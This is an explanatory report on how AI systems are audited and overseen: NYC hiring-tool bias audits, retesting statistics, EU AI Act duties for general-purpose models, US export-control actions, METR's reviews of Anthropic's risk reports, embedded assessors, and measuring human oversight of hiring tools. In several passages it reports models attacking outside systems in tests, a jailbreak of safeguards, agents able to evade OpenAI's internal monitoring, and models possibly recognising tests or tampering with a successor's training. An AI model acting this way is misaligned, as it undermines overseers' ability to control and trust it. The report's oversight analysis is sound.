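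The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people, or gives them an above-average score, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. It then divides each group's rate by the highest rate. If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 21% of women, the women's *impact ratio* is 0.7. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning level, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 can publish that result and keep using the tool, although it may face a discrimination claim under other laws. The audit does not cover age or disability, so it would not show whether a tool marks down older applicants.

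*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, measured compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found published audits for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3.3%).

The 95% of employers for which no audit was found did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have decided that theirs was outside the definition, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers can make that decision privately, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer had to publish one. The researchers called this "null compliance".

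The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints about these hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. The department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also tested the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the right department.

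The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts separately, so fines could add up for a company that the city caught. But the city relied mainly on complaints, and applicants who have received no notice rarely know there is anything to complain about.

### The cost of testing again

Repeated tests also create a statistical problem. Suppose a system's failure rate is exactly at the unacceptable limit, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing such a system. If the provider may try again after every failure, with fresh test cases each time, the chance of at least one pass in 14 tries is

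1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

The system has not improved, and each test was sound on its own. An authority that saw only the successful test would have no reason to doubt its result.

A yearly test that a system must pass to stay on the market has the opposite problem. If a good system has a 94% chance of passing each year, it has only about a 54% chance of passing ten years in a row. Before withdrawing a system that failed, an authority would want to know whether it had deteriorated or failed by chance.

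deVadoss's Proposition 3 compares three ways to budget for errors when a company withdraws a system and applies for approval again. Under a *fixed reset*, every test has the same 5% error rate. This is the usual practice, according to deVadoss, and it puts no limit on the total risk. Under *halving*, the first test has an error rate of 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on. These rates never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of even one wrong approval stays below 5% however often the company applies.

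The remaining rule, *α-investing*, gives the company a small initial allowance of error, and the company stakes part of it on each test. The allowance shrinks by slightly more than the stake if the system fails and grows if it passes. With an allowance of 0.04 and a test at a 2% error rate, a failure would reduce the allowance to about 0.02, while a pass could raise it to 0.09. The rule limits wrong approvals as a share of all approvals, but not the chance that at least one occurs.

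deVadoss simulated 24 applications in a row, each with a test on 400 cases and a limit of 5% failures. On average, 70% of the systems were acceptable, with a failure rate of 2%, and the rest were exactly at the limit.

| Rule | Acceptable systems approved | Chance of at least one wrong approval | Wrong approvals, roughly as a share of all approvals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed reset | 94% | 23% | 1.6% |
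| Halving | 21% | 1% | 0.3% |
| α-investing | 92% | 34% | 2.7% |

Halving protects the public best but soon makes approval almost impossible, even for good systems. Much of this difficulty comes from keeping the test at 400 cases. To show that a tumour detector misses fewer than 1% of tumours, its maker would need 368 trials without a miss for the first application under halving, and 1,264 for the fourteenth. That is expensive, but the number of trials grows steadily, by about 69 per application.

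deVadoss prefers α-investing to the fixed reset because it comes with a guarantee. In this simulation, though, the fixed reset did slightly better on all three measures. The probable reason is that most of the systems were good, so the balance grew and the company could afford tests with error rates above 5%. The guarantee matters more when most applications are bad. The balance then shrinks and the tests become stricter, while a fixed reset goes on approving up to one in twenty borderline systems.

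The choice of rule matters little when a system is clearly bad. When deVadoss gave the unacceptable systems a failure rate of 8%, wrong approvals almost disappeared under all three rules.

A company could also get around any of these budgets by presenting one system as several, each with its own budget. deVadoss would therefore give each company a single budget to divide among its systems as it likes. The authority would have to know which systems belong to which company and see the failed tests as well as the successful ones. The AI Act does not limit how many times a provider may test a hiring tool under internal control. The provider must keep its test logs, but an authority would have to ask for them to find out how many times the tool was tested before it passed.

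### Comparison over time

A single assessment shows whether a system meets a standard, and repeating it can show whether the system is getting better or worse. Suppose a hiring tool's impact ratio for women is 0.88 one year, then 0.85, 0.82 and 0.79 over the next three. An auditor who saw only one of these results might dismiss it as chance, but one who saw all four would have reason to look for a cause.

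Results from different reviews are comparable only if each review measures the same thing. New York's rules make this difficult, because an auditor can sometimes use pooled data from several employers, and the pool may change from year to year. A better method is to test the system at each review on a fixed set of cases, which serves as a baseline, and on a set of recent cases, which shows how it performs on the people it now assesses. The reviewer should keep the fixed set secret, because a provider that knew the cases could train the system to pass them.

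Reviews become a formality when the provider can resubmit last year's report with a new date, when no result would stop it from selling the system, or when nobody notices a missing report. This is hard to detect from the outcomes alone, because a notified body that renews every certificate may have clients whose systems are all sound, or reviewers who don't look very hard. An authority can find out by reassessing a random sample of the renewed systems itself, as the Comptroller's auditors did with the 32 companies in New York.

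## Checks on the most capable general-purpose models

A reviewer can compare this year's version of a hiring tool with the one its vendor first assessed, because both are meant to rank applicants. The language model underneath has no fixed purpose, since it may also write software, draft radiology reports and help students with homework.

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems built on them. No notified body certifies a model, and the CE marking on a hiring tool covers only the tool.

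### Why product assessment fits poorly

Conformity assessment relies on a system's intended purpose, which testers use to decide what cases to collect. The maker of a tumour-detection system can gather 299 scans with confirmed tumours, but nobody can draw a representative sample of everything people might ask a general-purpose model to do. Developers instead test for particular dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and a good result on one danger is little evidence about the others.

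Product law also begins to apply when a product reaches the market, but AI companies use their best models before selling them. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes a model that no customer had access to but that Anthropic's staff used heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks.

Frequent updates also make assessment harder. A developer can make a model more capable without retraining it, by connecting it to a new tool or giving it more computing time per question. If every such change required a new conformity assessment, the assessor would often still be working on one version when the next was ready.

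### Notification, framework and Model Report

The EU's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common approximation multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs

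6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

operations, just over the limit. Since a developer usually chooses both numbers before training starts, it can often predict the result. Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can designate smaller models that do.

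Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article gives little detail. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) expands it into ten commitments on safety and security.

A company that signs the Code first writes a *safety framework*, which sets out how the company will measure dangerous capabilities, what level of risk it will accept, what safeguards each level requires and when it will test during development. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also name who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles: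 overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

The company then applies the framework to a particular model in a *Model Report*. It must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would undermine that judgement. The report includes the company's test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any reports by outside evaluators. The Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

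| When | What a signatory must do |
| --- | --- |
| Within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of knowing it will | Notify the Commission |
| Within four weeks of that notification, and at least two weeks before release | Complete the safety framework |
| During development | Run lighter tests at the points set in the framework |
| By release | Send the AI Office the Model Report |
| After release | Monitor the model, report serious incidents, update the Model Report and review the framework every year |

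A company acting in good faith can send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. After release, it must update the report whenever it has reason to think its justification no longer holds. It must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. It must also finish a new assessment before offering customers a change that would undermine the justification, such as giving the model a powerful new tool. These rules suit frequently updated models better than a certificate for one version would.

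The incident deadlines largely match those for high-risk systems. The Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, according to the law firm BCLP.

The Code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports that signing creates no presumption of conformity and that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models.

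### What the AI Office can do with a report

The AI Office receives the Model Report without having to ask for it, whereas a market surveillance authority must request a hiring vendor's technical documentation. But the developer does not need the Office's approval to release the model, and can do so on the same day it sends the report, before any official has read it.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through the Office, has been able to enforce the rules in stages. First, it can demand documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this it can require access to the model, including its source code, through the programming interface or other technical means. Finally, it can order the company to comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or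 recall the model. The maximum fine is the same as for large providers of high-risk systems.

A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Office an alert about a model. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the panel also contributed to the Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about this year's incidents.

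The Office's only known enforcement so far has been requests for information, and most of its evidence comes from the companies. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups object that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Office already has the legal power to do much of this, but it needs staff and equipment to repeat a large developer's tests, and a reason to check one claim rather than another.

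### Early access in the United States

The United States has a voluntary check before release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the order expressly barred mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

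Shortly afterwards, on 12 June, the Commerce Department banned anyone who was not a US national from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban extended to foreign employees of American companies. In response, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day. The government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Both models returned on 1 July.

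Anthropic said the government believed it had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the company's reply that a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Whether the recall was justified depends on three things that one successful bypass does not establish: what the bypass allowed, how easily others could find it and whether rival models had the same weakness.

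The legal basis was also doubtful. American export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that this rule fits chatbots poorly, because the outputs a foreign user might obtain do not exist yet and the Commerce Department has said that potential access is not a release. The department could have controlled the model through its list of restricted items, but it had rescinded the relevant rule in May 2025. Lawfare called the episode the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

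A later Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), argues that the result is licensing in practice. No law requires developers to get permission, but since June every developer has known that the government can remove a model from sale. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also describes an emerging de facto licensing system, so critics from different political camps largely agree.

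The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but a licensing system normally has public criteria, a decision deadline and a way to appeal. The June episode had little of this, so a customer could not tell from Fable 5's return what officials had tested or what result had satisfied them. The EU's process is slower and lets a model onto the market without approval, but the Act lists the grounds on which the Commission can remove it.

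### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on requiring developers to publish information. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

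Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. It could exclude an intrusion into another company's servers that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face.

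California also requires large developers to send the emergency office, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public does not see these summaries, but the office receives them even if the developer never releases a model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will add similar publication duties. Large developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Neither state requires its officials to test a model before release.

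### What METR could establish about Anthropic's models

Anthropic publishes a risk report every few months. The August 2026 edition covers its models as of 15 July, including the unreleased Model 2. In it, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February. It attributed the change to incidents in which its models attacked outside systems during tests.

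Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if either judgement were wrong. Anthropic also lists reasons for doubt, including that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes and that their abilities could change suddenly as they grow.

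Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

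Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

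The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating, because safeguards that work may also protect against the next model, while limited ability becomes less reassuring with every improvement. METR published its review on 20 October, more than three months after the date it covered, and Anthropic had released another model by then.

METR's work on a different risk shows that better access can change a reviewer's conclusion. Anthropic also assesses whether AI is speeding up its own research so much that safety work can't keep up, and it uses a doubling of the pace of progress as an early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's case that this risk was very low. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the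 conclusion if it had seen only the report.

For the August edition, METR saw a private version of the report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded that they had not, though with less confidence than before.

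Readers cannot check much of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Deeper access gave METR better grounds for its judgement but made the public more reliant on that judgement.

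### Resident assessors

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners working inside the banks they supervise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November.

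| Assessor | Scope | Control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Broad risk assessments, with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
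| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks from early December | The quality of selected internal alignment tests | As for Apollo, and no published results on internal-only models |

METR will also work at OpenAI. It will first look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than independent assessment. He praises the choice of partners but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

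Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. The public knows least about this model, but Transluce cannot publish what it finds about it. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Conversations with staff are another weak point. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it has not approved in advance. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose any refusal to confirm. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale criticises these limits in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and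 points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

These restrictions matter because some failures are organisational, such as the gap in communication between OpenAI's teams before the Hugging Face intrusion. Assessors are more likely to find such a gap in messages and conversations than in test results. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

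Anthropic's terms are stronger on access and publication, at least for METR. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Neither company's arrangement is as strong as bank examination. A bank examiner has legal powers and works for an authority that can restrict the bank, whereas METR works under an agreement with the company it assesses and cannot order that company to stop using a model.

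### Risk before release

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also tamper with its successor's training while the company uses it internally. Much of the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone does not cover.

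A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can happen before release. Suppose a company's staff give a new model 10,000 tasks a day for 90 days before it goes on sale, and the model does serious damage in one task in a million. Over 900,000 tasks, the chance of at least one such event is

1 − e^(−0.9) ≈ 59%

A perfect check on release day would more likely than not come too late to prevent the first one.

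METR studied AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to a summary by URIBurner (2026), METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations but could not have made them hard to shut down.

EU law is weakest at this stage. Under the Code, companies should assess risk throughout a model's life, including before release. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that a model like Model 2 is outside the rules while only the developer's own staff use it. Even if the rules do apply, the Model Report is not due until release.

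Release is still the natural time to check for the risk of misuse by customers. A company's own staff are unlikely to ask a model for help with a bioweapon or a bank fraud, but some of its millions of customers may. A dangerous model is also harder to withdraw after release, especially if the developer lets people download it.

Continuing access works better for risks from internal use because an assessor can find a weakness while the company can still fix it. In the summer of 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs at all when the testing began. A test of the finished model would probably not have revealed this gap. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at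 least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

Even with access, assessors may not look in the right place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through roughly 481 million transcripts, too many for people to read. At that scale, assessors have to rely on samples and AI tools, which may miss things.

OpenAI's pilots are also temporary. Transluce's pilot will end in January 2027, and Apollo's is due to last four months. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details are not final. A model that OpenAI starts using internally next summer will have an outside assessor only if the company renews or extends these agreements.

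## Human oversight assessed at each stage

Most high-risk AI systems are overseen directly by the person who reads the output and decides what to do with it, such as a recruiter or doctor. Article 14 of the AI Act requires this oversight. It depends on both the software and the people using it, and those people only become involved after the sale, so the evidence changes a great deal between stages.

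### What the provider and the employer each have to do

Article 14, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, requires the provider to supply a system that enables the people overseeing it to do five things:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
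- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system with a button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

The provider of an applicant-ranking tool can build human oversight measures into the software, describe measures for the employer to carry out, or do both. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but is otherwise free to organise its own staff.

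Both companies must also support the development of "AI literacy" among the people who operate the tool for them. Under the original Act, they had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy as far as they could. The 2026 amendment removed that requirement and made clear that they need not guarantee any individual a particular level.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) connects the Article 14 list to three conditions. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, enough self-control to use that power, and access to the relevant information. A vendor can supply the power and much of the information, but self-control depends largely on how tired, rushed or bored the recruiter is.

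The division of duties between provider and deployer is awkward for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias, although the bias arises when the deployer uses the system.

| Stage | Who is responsible for oversight | What a checker can examine | What remains unknown |
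| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before sale | The provider | Interface, instructions, stop function, user trial | Who will review the rankings, and under what pressure |
| Registration | The provider, and a public employer for its own entry | Declared purpose, responsible party, instructions | Whether anybody reviews the rankings |
| Use | Mainly the employer | Staffing, training, workload, override logs | The errors that reviewers accept |
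| After an incident | Depends on the cause | What this reviewer saw, could do and had time to do | How often other reviewers miss the same fault |
| Review | The employer for its staff, the provider for the tool | New results on comparable test cases | How reviewers will perform afterwards |

### Before sale

An assessor can check much of the software in an afternoon. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the assessor can check whether a recruiter can open the CV of an applicant ranked 40th or sees only the top five, and whether accepting a ranking takes one click while changing it takes six and a written explanation. The assessor should also press the stop button halfway through a batch to check that the tool stops in a safe state, which presumably means that unranked applications stay in the queue and no automatic rejection emails go out.

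The instructions for use must describe the tool's oversight measures and known limitations. A recruiter who knows that the tool often misreads foreign qualifications knows where to start checking. But the vendor may not be aware of such a limitation. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn the Act's requirements into questions for developers of recruitment tools. They warn that when a vendor builds on another company's language model, the vendor's incomplete knowledge of the model can also make it harder for the employer to oversee the tool.

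None of these inspections shows whether a recruiter will notice a bad recommendation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to assess oversight. In the first, an assessor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that a stop button exists and that the overseer has been told about automation bias. In the second, an empirical test, people monitor the system for a set time while researchers record which errors they catch. The checklist is cheap, but ineffective oversight can pass it. The test measures oversight directly, but it is expensive, needs trained researchers, and its results may not apply to another workplace.

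Suppose the vendor runs a trial in which the tool makes 1,000 recommendations, each to interview or reject one applicant. Experienced recruiters have already agreed which applicants meet the employer's criteria, so the vendor knows that 50 of the recommendations are wrong. The reviewers in the trial catch 30 of the 50, or 60%. With so few errors, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 45% to 74%.

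Even that range applies to people who knew they were in a trial, had probably just finished training and had no vacancies of their own to fill. The vendor assesses itself under the internal control procedure, and Article 14 does not expressly require it to run such a trial.

### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

In the most relevant experiment, described in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose job applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white men, two were men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked beforehand that the other four were about equally qualified.

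Everyone did the first round without AI. In the other rounds they saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant picked more white than non-white candidates for a high-status job:

| Recommendations | Favoured white candidates |
| --- | --- |
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 75% |
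| Severe bias towards white candidates | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 9% |

Under moderate bias, participants favoured white candidates at almost exactly the rate the AI did. They resisted severe bias a little, since the AI then recommended candidates from only one group. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still followed them to some extent. When the AI severely favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants were 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates than when they had no recommendations.

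The participants were online workers, not recruiters, and faced no consequences for bad choices. Because the candidates were equally good, following the AI was a reasonable choice in any single round. The experiment therefore shows how easily people pass on a biased pattern, but not how often they would let through an applicant who can't do the job. The result is still worrying for employers who rely on human review as their safeguard. In University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review.

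People also miss errors when no machine is advising them. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises controlled trials in which researchers inserted errors or weaknesses into scientific manuscripts. Expert reviewers found between a quarter and a third of them, and training helped little. A person who caught 60% of a hiring tool's errors would be doing well by comparison, although errors in a CV ranking may be easier to spot than those in a scientific paper.

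Telling people about automation bias is unlikely to be enough to prevent it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. Explanations can also make people trust a wrong recommendation more. Green finds more promise in asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's. A vendor could try this by hiding the ranking until the recruiter has read a few CVs, and comparing how often recruiters catch errors with and without the change.

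### Registration and daily use

A reader of the instructions in the tool's EU database entry can find out what oversight the vendor recommends, but not whether an employer has assigned anyone to do it.

Once an employer is using the tool, an authority can ask who reviews the rankings, what training they had and whether they may overrule the tool without asking a manager. Workload records can show whether reviewers have enough time, even before the authority examines individual decisions. At one minute per applicant, roughly what Wilson and colleagues allowed for each serious candidate, 1,000 recommendations take almost 17 hours to review. If the employer sets aside four hours, the recruiter has about 14 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to find a reason to override the tool, even with the authority to do so.

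In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. They also cite decades of research showing that people are poor at watching passively for rare faults.

A second reviewer can help. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) normally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. The Act has no such rule for hiring. Two reviewers who each independently catch 60% of errors would together catch 84%. That figure falls if the second sees the first one's verdict, or if each assumes the other is checking properly. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of the latter between two designated overseers when they applied a template for documenting oversight to a hiring case.

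### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Logs can show how often recruiters override the tool. An employer might take a very low rate as a sign of inattentive recruiters or of a good tool, but cannot tell which from the rate alone.

Suppose that after a year of routine use, the tool again makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, but the reviewers catch only 5. The table compares this with the trial and with two other possibilities:

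| Situation | Errors by the tool | Errors caught | Sound recommendations overridden | Override rate | Wrong decisions left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial before sale | 50 | 30 | 0 | 3% | 20 |
| After a year | 50 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 45 |
| Better tool, attentive reviewers | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Same tool, careless overrides | 50 | 5 | 25 | 3% | 70 |

In the second and third rows, both logs record five overrides, but one employer is left with 45 wrong decisions and the other with 3. In the last row, the override rate is as high as in the trial, yet the reviewers added more errors than they removed. Without review, the employer would have made only 50 wrong decisions.

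If e is the tool's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch and w the share of sound recommendations they wrongly override, then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × w

The logs give the rate on the left-hand side of the equation, but many combinations of the three unknowns on the right produce the same rate. Asking reviewers to write down a reason for each override helps to estimate w, because someone can check whether the reasons are good. It doesn't reveal the missed errors, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong recommendation leaves the same record as one who accepts a correct one.

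### Re-judging a random sample

To find the missed errors, somebody has to look at the recommendations that reviewers accepted. After a year there are 995 of these, of which 45 are wrong. The employer draws 200 at random and gives the applications to an experienced recruiter who sees neither the tool's recommendation nor the first reviewer's decision. On average, the sample contains 9 wrong decisions. From 9 in 200, the employer can estimate the total:

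9 / 200 × 995 ≈ 45 missed errors

It can also check whether all five overrides were correct. If they were, the reviewers caught 5 of about 50 errors, or 10%. Allowing for sampling error, they probably missed between 20 and 80 errors, so the catch rate is between 6% and 20%. That range is wide, but it is far enough below 60% to show that the trial result no longer applies to this workplace.

The new judge also makes mistakes, which matter because real errors are rare. A judge who marks 5% of sound decisions as errors would add about 10 false alarms to the 9 real errors, roughly doubling the apparent total. A panel should therefore discuss the disputed cases before anyone counts them. A panel of AI models would be cheaper but less independent than it looks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine model judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth about two independent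 votes.

Another method is to plant known errors in the queue. Airport X-ray machines sometimes test security staff this way, by adding an image of a fictional weapon to a real bag. An employer could insert 20 invented applicants with wrong recommendations and remove them before anybody arranges an interview. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors would find at least seven of the 20 more than 99% of the time, while reviewers who catch 10% would do so less than 1% of the time. Planted cases measure vigilance with little effort, but they cover only the mistakes somebody thought to invent, and reviewers may learn to recognise them.

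Neither method is good at finding discrimination. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, a second judge would have approved almost every choice because all the serious candidates were qualified. The bias appeared only when the researchers added up many choices. An employer therefore also has to compare selection rates between groups. Gaube and colleagues call this *systemic oversight*, which relies on data from many decisions, and distinguish it from *real-time oversight* of single outputs. It is unfair to expect a recruiter who sees one vacancy at a time to do both.

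Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias will be hard to prove in law, because for many decisions nobody can say what the unbiased outcome would have been. Re-judging applications avoids part of this problem by checking only whether each applicant met the employer's written criteria.

### After an incident

When the 58-year-old applicant complains that the tool ranked her 40th out of 60, investigators have to ask whether this particular recruiter could have noticed and acted in time, which they can't determine from an average catch rate.

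Gaube and colleagues list conditions for monitoring and intervention that suit the investigation well. An investigator can use them to check whether her CV was available to the recruiter, whether anything on the screen drew attention to it, and whether a competent person would have understood that something was wrong. The investigator can also check whether the recruiter had the authority and skill to move her up the list, and whether this was still possible or the tool had already sent the rejections overnight.

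The answers help decide who is responsible. If the vendor designed a screen that hides everyone below fifth place, the fault is mainly in the product. If the screen was adequate but the employer allowed 14 seconds per applicant, the employer has probably failed to provide the support that Article 26 requires. If the recruiter had the CV and plenty of time but did not open it, the mistake looks like the recruiter's own. Even then, the Act's duties fall on the employer, which chose and trained the recruiter and should have noticed if nobody was opening CVs.

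Preserved logs can show what the recruiter opened and for how long, but may not show whether the problem was visible. If the tool took a few points off an applicant's score for an early graduation year, the recruiter would have seen only a plausible ranking with a slightly weaker candidate further down, and retraining the recruiter would do little to help the next applicant.

### When oversight weakens

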